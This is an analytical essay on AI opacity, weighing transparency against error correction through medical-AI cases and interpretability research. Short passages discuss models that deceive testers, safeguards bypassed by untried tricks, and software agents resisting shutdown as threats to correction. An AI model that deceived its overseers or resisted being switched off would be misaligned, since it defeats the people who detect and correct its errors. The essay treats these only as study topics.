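# Must AI systems be transparent before we can safely rely on them, or is it enough that their errors can be found and corrected?

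## Opacity, delegation and the two views

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters on data until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody writes down the rules that the program ends up following. Its developers can test what it does, but they usually cannot explain step by step why a given input led to a given output. This is called opacity. A system is transparent to the extent that people can follow its steps well enough to explain and predict its behaviour.

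People delegate to opaque systems anyway, letting them decide or act within some stated scope without a person redoing each decision. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, mentions bail hearings, medical diagnosis and recruitment as procedures in which AI already plays a part. There are roughly two views on whether this is safe. On what we can call the elimination view, high-stakes delegation is safe only if people understand the system's internals. On the tolerance view, it can be safe despite opacity if people find and correct the errors in time.

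### What makes a process opaque

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Which steps are relevant depends partly on the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a line of a proof that another would skip as trivial.

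*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) distinguishes two ways a person can lack this knowledge. They may have no access to the steps, or they may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time available. Someone who knows a processor's circuitry can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world". With a large simulation, the same person could look up any step but would not live long enough to check them all. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser 2026) ties the definition more closely to decisions, focusing on whether the responsible person can survey the steps in a timely manner. This seems the right emphasis for delegation, since an explanation that arrives a month after the surgeon has operated comes too late to help the patient.

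Opacity has several causes, and they call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself. If a bank hides its scoring rule, disclosure solves the problem. If the rule is public but the customer cannot read code, an expert can read it for them. Neither remedy helps when the model is too big for anyone to understand. Only this last case is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, and it is the one the two views disagree about, because no law or order can remove it.

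*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) borrows from Anders Søgaard a distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, because the result is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why the finished model turns a certain input into a certain output, because it has more parameters than a person can hold in mind. A doctor who doubts a single diagnosis runs into inference opacity. An engineer who wants to stop the same misdiagnosis from recurring also runs into training opacity, since nobody can say which examples caused the error.

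AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity* notes the puzzle that we know everything that goes on inside neural networks, and yet their designers call them opaque. One contributor to Communications of the ACM concludes that deep learning is really a "white box" whose results do not fit our familiar concepts. That is true of the arithmetic. A network classifies a photograph of a mole by multiplying and adding numbers over many steps, and anyone with the file could print out every step. But the printout would not describe the calculation in a dermatologist's terms, by showing which of the millions of products amount to "irregular border" and how much they weighed in the result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would leave us with "a mountain of computer tape", and we would still have to find the turbulence and the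 temperature in it.

Opacity in this sense comes in degrees. *Opacity thought through* proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Vaassen likewise holds that a system is more transparent the better a person can grasp the causes of its outputs. A person may know only some of the causes, or understand only some of the outputs. There is some dispute over whether opacity always comes from the limitations of the person inspecting the system. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that certain instances do not. If he is right, training inspectors better would not remove those instances.

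### The case for each view

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues forcefully for something close to the elimination view. He co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which invests in interpretability (research that tries to explain a trained network from its internal computations) and hopes to profit from it. He argues that ordinary software does what programmers wrote it to do, whereas a trained network acquires behaviour that nobody chose, so its makers cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. In his view, testing from outside does not solve this problem. Testers can discover that a trick gets a model past its safeguards only by happening to try it, and if the worry is that a model deceives people, they cannot rely on its outward behaviour as evidence. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He also argues that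 where a few mistakes would do great harm, we need a limit on the range of possible errors, which he thinks looking inside the model could help to supply. He expects very capable systems, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Hatherley and colleagues report that some experts want to ban black-box systems from high-stakes decisions entirely. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, warns of the danger of relying on unexplained answers, though he grants that trial and error has benefits and gives aspirin as an example. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from scientists' trust in colleagues whose work they depend on but cannot check. On the account she examines, trust makes sense only towards agents who answer for what they do,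 and an essentially opaque program does not.

Defenders of tolerance reply that people have long relied on things they could not fully inspect, often rightly. Schliesser recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling, even though they were inscrutable in practice. Vaassen credits Zerilli and colleagues with the objection that demanding full transparency only of machines is a double standard, since we let judges and committees decide important matters without knowing how their brains work. Durán and Formanek develop the point into a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that evidence that a process is reliable can justify belief in its results even if nobody can fully inspect the process. A reply to Amodei in VentureBeat argues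 in more everyday terms that what matters for most technologies is whether they perform reliably under real conditions.

The precedents from science are good evidence for tolerating opacity in science. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* argues that opacity need not prevent justified breakthroughs when the model is considered as part of a wider process of discovery. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, as a case in which researchers rely on an opaque system without needing to trust it. But a wrong prediction in a laboratory often does no more harm than a failed experiment. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes the bolder claim that opacity can also be tolerated in matters of life and death, in medicine and war. He would have people act as "handlers" of opaque systems, much as a handler works with a dog whose mind is closed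 to them, and take responsibility for what happens.

Many people hold positions between the two views. Amodei himself says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance helps diagnose more problems. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that only approximate what a medical system computes, arguing that an approximation can still help a clinician. Vaassen wants some transparency even from a perfectly reliable and fair system, because an applicant who cannot learn why an algorithm turned her down cannot work out what to change, and so loses some control over her life. This concern has little to do with safety, and correcting errors, however promptly, would not address it.

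### What tolerance requires

The tolerance view assumes that errors can be corrected, which requires three things. First, somebody must notice the error. *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* observes that users of current language models often cannot spot the mistakes at a glance, so a quick check by a busy person will often miss them. Second, whoever notices must be able to act. A clerk who sees a wrong refusal but has no authority to reverse it cannot correct it, and neither can an operator whose software agent resists being switched off (an agent that accepts correction without resistance is called corrigible). Third, the harm must still be reversible. This depends on the detection lag, the time between an error and its identification by someone able to act on it. A week's lag may be tolerable for a mistaken invoice but not for a mistaken amputation. Correctability, the property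 that errors can be found and put right, therefore depends on the system, the people and the institutions together.

A simple formula keeps these conditions apart. Let

- p be the error rate, the chance that the system gets a task wrong;
- d the chance that someone identifies an error in time;
- c the chance that an identified error gets corrected;
- H the full harm of an uncorrected error;
- h the residual harm that remains after correction.

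An error escapes correction unless someone both identifies it and corrects it, and the chance of both is d times c. The expected loss per task is then

L = p[(1 − dc)H + dc·h].

A system that performs 10,000 tasks with an error rate of 1% (p = 0.01) makes about 100 errors. If people identify 95% of these in time (d = 0.95) and correct 90% of those they identify (c = 0.9), they correct 85.5 on average and leave 14.5 uncorrected. If, for illustration, an uncorrected error costs €1,000 and a corrected one €50, the total loss is €14,500 plus €4,275, or about €1.88 per task, compared with €10 per task if nobody corrected anything. If delegation saves €5 per task before these losses, it is worthwhile only because people correct errors. Calculating this doesn't require looking inside the system.

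If H is instead €10 million and everything else stays the same, the 14.5 errors cost €145 million, or €14,500 per task. To bring the loss back below the €5 saved, no more than about one error in 20,000 could escape correction. That would be hard to achieve and harder to demonstrate. Showing it by trial with 95% confidence would require observing about 60,000 errors without a single escape, which at this error rate means six million tasks.

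If the harm is irreversible, correction cannot reduce it, so h equals H and the formula becomes L = pH, without d or c. Finding the error may still prevent the next one, but only a lower error rate or a smaller H protects the current task. Kapoor, whom VentureBeat cites, notes that a model is only as powerful as the interfaces people give it, so an operator can sometimes reduce H without any transparency by limiting what the system can access.

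Transparency could enter at three places. Developers who understand a model might remove faults before release (lower p), a user who sees the grounds of an output might catch more of the bad ones (higher d), and an engineer who can locate a fault might repair it more dependably (higher c). How much each is worth depends on where the arrangement is weak. For the 10,000 tasks above:

| Change | Errors | Corrected | Uncorrected |
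|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| Error rate halved (p = 0.5%) | 50 | 42.75 | 7.25 |
| Every error identified (d = 1) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Every identified error corrected (c = 1) | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Here even perfect detection would leave more errors uncorrected than giving people the means to act on the errors they already detect. Explanations can raise d, but they do not always do so. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw a map of the image regions that most influenced the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists with the black box alone. Experts with such explanations were also more likely to overrule wrong outputs. However, Hatherley and colleagues also cite Vered and colleagues, who found that explanations sometimes made people more likely to defer to the machine.

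The formula's result depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and opacity makes some of them hard to measure. Measuring p first requires deciding what counts as an error. Wood describes a weapon system that reliably finds and strikes enemy vehicles but takes no account of whether civilians are nearby. If only missed vehicles count as errors, the system makes almost none. An organisation's records also contain only the errors that somebody noticed. If 95 errors were identified, there may have been 100 errors with d = 0.95, or 500 with d = 0.19, in which case more than 400 went uncorrected. To tell these cases apart, someone has to recheck a random sample of tasks by independent means, which is possible only if such means exist.

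Using averages can also understate the loss. Suppose that one of the 100 errors costs €1 million and the others €1,000 each, and that people still identify 95 of them but miss the €1 million one. Leaving residual harm aside, the loss is about €1,013,500, more than six times what the formula gives with the average H and the average d. Amodei's worry about deception raises the same problem. A system that hides what it does would lower d for the errors that matter most, and a good record of detecting ordinary mistakes would not be evidence that the system isn't deceptive.

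## Black-box diagnosis in medicine

Doctors relied on things they could not explain long before neural networks existed, so medicine is the oldest testing ground for the tolerance view. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to argue that medical AI does not have to be explainable, and several later papers are at least partly replies to him.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

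London starts from the seemingly reasonable demand that experts justify what they recommend. In some fields they can. A structural engineer can say what load a beam will carry and why a thinner one would fail, because engineers have good models of the causes at work. A neural network that classifies retinal scans is instead fitted to regularities in its training data, and nobody knows how these relate to the causes of the disease. Critics conclude that doctors should not rely on such a network.

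London replies that medicine rarely meets the engineer's standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions.

He also thinks explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. High-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for end-stage breast cancer has a similar history. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the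 control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most of them presumably had a plausible explanation for why they should work.

Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements either. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, and a doctor who allows for this relies on associations that she may be unable to explain and that an equally qualified colleague might not share. *The Deception of Certainty* notes that London compares the opacity of the network to that of the clinician's thinking.

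London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, tested accuracy should matter more than explainability. If a readable model misses more cancers than an opaque one, choosing the readable model leads to more deaths, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

London wants more evidence than a good score before anyone trusts a model. Regulators would limit each model to the specific tasks on which someone has tested it, somewhat as they license a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on several datasets and look for the circumstances in which its accuracy falls. Before hospitals adopted it, a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, would compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits would continue after adoption. In this version of the tolerance view, much of the error-finding happens before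 deployment.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, and it treats the lithium example as the best objection to its position. The analogy between drugs and models is limited, though, because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital and the bodies that absorb it are fairly similar, while a model's inputs depend on local equipment, record-keeping and patients. One of the rebuttals collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that people often take the results of drug trials to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model's performance can drop severely at another hospital in the same city. The history of medicine still supports relying on tested things that nobody can explain, but a successful test in one place is probably weaker evidence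 of how a model will perform elsewhere than of how a drug will.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument depends on the state of medical knowledge, but computational reliabilism is meant to apply more widely. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations and named four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

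In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. On the transparency definition, someone must show the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the believer must have reason to think that this was the actual path. On the reliabilist definition, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm is one that would yield true outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, not only those it has already handled.

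Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán proposes to infer it from three types of reliability indicator. The most familiar type covers technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and validation against data from earlier patients. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults, lacked such indicators. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to contain a software failure.

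Another type concerns scientific practice, including whether the algorithm builds on established concepts and theories and whether people with the right expertise shaped it. Durán also includes in this type the possibility that an algorithm is reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local clinicians.

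The remaining type is social, and consists of debate, replication and testing by the relevant community. The BenevolentAI system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team behind the proposal largely accepted this, and further laboratory tests supported the proposal for other patients. The researchers could debate the drug's effects without tracing how the program had found it.

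Durán's main example of high accuracy without reliability is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used over 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.954, which means it would score a randomly chosen criminal higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal about 95% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

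Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contains nothing about either. It measures things like the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, which no accepted theory of crime connects with criminality.

Durán introduces the case by saying that transparency would justify the belief that a given suspect is a criminal, presumably because someone could trace the verdict back to the facial features that produced it. But when he works through the case, he says that transparency is of little help, because it would be circular to justify an output by the functions that generated it. In a footnote he grants that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant. These remarks don't fit together very well. The most defensible version of his point seems to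 be that knowing how an algorithm reached a verdict is not enough to justify believing it. Transparency could still be very useful for *rejecting* verdicts. If a detective learned that a suspect's score rested on the shape of his mouth, he would have an excellent reason to ignore the score.

The theory also has an internal gap. It defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are mostly true, and the outputs on Wu and Zhang's photographs were mostly true. Durán bases his verdict on the indicators instead, and he acknowledges that he has not settled how to weigh them when they conflict. A hospital could use his list to decide what evidence to collect, but not how much is enough. The definition does not account for harm either, so an algorithm could meet it and still be too dangerous to use.

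### A trial that measured outcomes

Mammography screening offers some of the best evidence of the kind London asks for. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. This catches more cancers than a single reading but takes more of radiologists' time, and they are in short supply. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

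*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a deep-learning program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious regions. Only the radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

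The investigators could stop the trial if screening with AI found as few as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual rate of about 5 in the region. After about 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 in the control group, so they continued. *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly points out that this difference was not yet statistically significant, and that the interim analysis showed only that detection had not declined.

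*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the women screened (105,915 after exclusions). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* gives the raw counts. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall.

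| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The whole confidence interval lies below this limit, so the AI-supported procedure was acceptable by this standard. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the data don't show that the procedure reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast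 cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The counts were lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the investigators' statement that the trial was too small to show superiority.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If the two groups started with about the same number of cancers, most of the 76 would not have come to light within two years without AI. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, but others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Lång and colleagues raised this worry at the interim stage about in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the full trial there were 68 of these with AI and 45 without, and about half of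 the increase was high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more confident that the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the extra ones were caught early.

None of these findings required inspecting the network's internal workings. If screening misses a cancer, the error comes to light when the woman falls ill or a later examination finds the cancer. This can take up to two years, which may be far too late for her, but it still lets the screening programme measure how often cancers are missed. The radiologist protects the individual patient by reading even the examinations that the program scores as low-risk. The interim data suggest that radiologists were not simply deferring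 to the program. It flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall all of these women except obvious false positives. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow once people regard the system as safe.

MASAI therefore supports tolerance of an opaque system in a fairly modest role. The program determined how many people would look at an image and drew their attention to parts of it. The trial tested version 1.7 of the software at a single centre, with one make of mammography machine and experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but there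 was almost no difference for interval cancers. This looks like an improvement, but it also means an update changes which women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can run new versions on them, and they say that any clinic using such a system needs to monitor its performance. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

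### How two hidden errors came to light

Testing went well in MASAI. Two other cases, both about pneumonia, are more informative about whether testing finds the errors that matter.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One model learned from images from both Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network, which had supplied no training data.

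The cause was that pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than the other. It appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore do well. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image of each kind at random, the chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73, and the model ranks all such pairs correctly. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the model has to guess and gets about half of them right. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

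They then trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. To test whether this ability affects diagnosis, they assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the diagnostic network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, its score rose on images from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

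Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the hospital system and department an image came from, but said they could not fully assess what else contributed. Some retellings say the network learned to recognise the scanner, which is more than the study established. The researchers discovered the problem by testing on outside data, but their search for its cause was partly internal, since they also mapped which image regions pointed to a particular hospital. A simpler check, scoring each source separately, would have raised suspicion even earlier. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, but 0.931 on the two combined.

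In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with colleagues in 2015. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. But another model trained on the same data, which consisted of readable rules, had a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule appeared because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably picked up the same pattern. They decided not to use it, mainly because it might contain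 other such patterns that nobody would see.

Outside data probably would not have exposed this error. If hospitals everywhere give asthmatic patients intensive care, asthma predicts survival everywhere, and records from any hospital would confirm the pattern. The prediction is correct only while these patients keep receiving that care, so it becomes false when a doctor uses it to send one of them home.

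A prospective trial of the kind London recommends could reveal the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it, and perhaps not even then. Suppose that using the network prevents 30 deaths among other patients and causes 20 among those with asthma. The trial would show 10 fewer deaths overall, and the investigators would see the problem only if they thought to analyse asthmatic patients separately.

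London replies that the model in the asthma case was actuarially correct, because it accurately predicted who would die *given standard care*. In his view, the mistake was to use it to judge who would be in danger without that care. If regulators limited models to the exact decisions they were validated for, nobody could have used this one to send patients home. Durán similarly argues that the model counts as unreliable because physicians assumed a shared baseline of care that the training data did not reflect.

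This is partly right. Someone could have found the error without opening a model by asking beforehand how treatment had affected the records. But nobody seems to have asked until they saw a readable rule. Doctors could also see from the readable model which patients were at risk, which a general worry about treatment effects would not have shown them. The neural network itself, however, stayed closed throughout. A transparent model of the same data helped, and requiring one is much less demanding than requiring the network itself to be transparent.

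### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, went further in 2019, arguing that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She is just as critical of adding explanations to a black box afterwards, because such an explanation is in effect a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If it always agreed with the original, we could discard the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell whether her patient's case is one of them.

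Her argument depends heavily on the claim that interpretable models can usually perform equally well, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age and blood pressure. One reason she gives is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so some of them are likely to be simple. Another is that people who can read a model notice faults in the data, and fixing these improves the next version. Caruana's later work provides some support. The model he and his colleagues presented in 2015 shows each factor's contribution as a curve that doctors can inspect and edit, and it was about as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best opaque methods they compared.

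Where this holds, London has little reason to object, since his complaint is about lost accuracy. He and Rudin disagree about how often transparency reduces accuracy, and the answer seems to vary with the type of data. A mammogram consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, so a short list of rules won't work. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data, but this doesn't establish that they would match the best opaque systems in a trial like MASAI.

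London also doubts that readability is as useful as it seems. He mentions a model in which a negative cocaine test raised a patient's predicted chance of returning to hospital. Anyone can read this, but it doesn't show what the test result indicates or what a doctor should do about it. A reader may mistake the association for a cause and act on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that people who use models designed to be explainable seem *less* able to spot and correct major errors, perhaps because they are overconfident. So reading a model can reveal an error, as in the asthma case, or can make people more likely to miss one. It probably matters who does the reading, since Caruana's colleagues had time to look for faults before deployment, and a doctor in the middle of a shift usually doesn't.

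A better argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that a diagnosis only helps if somebody acts on it. Suppose an opaque model identifies 90 of 100 cancers and doctors follow it in 80% of these cases, so that 72 patients get treatment. A readable model identifies only 85, but doctors follow it in 90% of these cases, so that 76 or 77 patients get treatment. In this example, choosing the more accurate model would lead to more deaths. The numbers are invented, and explanations might also lead doctors to follow wrong advice. But a trial like MASAI, in which radiologists use the system and the investigators count cancers, already includes the effects of doctors following or ignoring its advice, which a laboratory comparison of accuracy leaves out.

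### Doctors, machines and reasons

The charge of a double standard applies to medicine too, since doctors' judgements are often opaque. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of an intensive-care doctor whose decision to admit a patient depends partly on intuition or implicit bias. London adds that the reasons people give after a decision may be rationalisations rather than their actual reasons. On this view, patients are worse off when hospitals choose a less accurate model because they insist on explanations.

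The charge of a double standard is partly right, but there are reasons to treat doctors and models differently. A doctor with a mistaken belief about asthma harms her own patients, and a colleague may disagree with her. A model with the same fault may run in hundreds of hospitals and make the same mistake in all of them. This justifies stricter standards for the model, but not necessarily a requirement that it be explainable. Because a model can be copied, it is also easier to test. A hospital can run it on 100,000 old mammograms and measure the errors before relying on it, which nobody could ask of a new radiologist. The double-standard argument is therefore a reason not to require explanations routinely, but it doesn't weaken the case for stricter tests.

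Some authors think that doctors owe patients reasons, so even perfectly established accuracy would not be enough. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have at least a prima facie obligation to follow them. They would then pass on verdicts whose basis they could not meaningfully describe, which is hard to reconcile with the ideal of deciding together with an informed patient. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts much of what London says about medical uncertainty, but holds that fairness requires explanations when a system helps to allocate care.

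How much this matters depends on what the patient has to decide or accept. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient that it helps many people with her condition and that nobody is sure why. Many patients would be satisfied with that reason. Similarly, a woman recalled after a mammogram will soon have further tests, which will give her better evidence than any explanation of the network could. But a patient who doesn't get a hospital bed because a model scored her as low-risk may want to know whether something wrongly affected her score, and she cannot learn this from the model's average accuracy. If she had asthma, the model from the 1990s would have wrongly lowered her risk score because of it.

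## Reading a network neuron by neuron: how far opacity can be removed

The readable model that exposed the asthma error did not make the neural network itself readable. The elimination view requires people to understand the network they actually use. This condition is demanding but achievable if researchers can learn to read networks. Otherwise, it amounts to a ban on using neural networks for anything important. For years most researchers expected networks to be extremely hard to read, but several essays and papers from late 2026 argue that it is easier than they thought.

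### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation. It takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually look for the inputs that make it fire most strongly. If it fires only at pictures of dogs, they can reasonably call it a dog neuron.

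But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, where one neuron fired at both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, represent five concepts. "Dog" is A at 0.5 and B at 0, while "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5. Neither neuron represents a concept on its own. Sharing neurons saves space, but an input that involves both "dog" and "heart" may produce the pattern for "apple". The scheme still works if the concepts rarely occur together.

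If networks work this way, individual neurons are the wrong thing to read. Researchers therefore looked for features, patterns of activation that each stand for one concept. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

This worked well on small models, but the optimism had faded by 2024–2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors and other tools built on features generally did no better than simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about the field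 on the Stanford website of the linguist Christopher Potts, similarly criticizes sparse autoencoders for losing even to simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. Rudin's objection in principle to explaining one model with another also applies here, because someone who reads the autoencoder is reading an approximation of the network.

Researchers also study circuits, which are groups of connected neurons or features that together produce some behaviour. If someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one group of neurons might produce "Texas" and another might use this to produce "Austin". Circuits probably matter more for safety than single neurons do, because a harmful action usually involves many neurons.

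### The cat and car neuron again

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata said that he and his colleagues had misread the cat and car neuron, which their 2020 paper had made famous. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts together, so researchers can study the neurons directly. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that stands to gain if he is right. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

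When he looked back at the old images, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car both contain a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires at pool tables, but not at a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

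The new description is better than the old one because it makes predictions. Nobody who thought the neuron responded to a mixture of cats and cars would have expected it to fire at a pool table. The dobermann and the snail are equally important tests, because a vague enough description would fit anything the neuron fired at.

Cammarata also returns to the circuit that first suggested superposition. In it, the network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons to store it for later layers. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with that structure.

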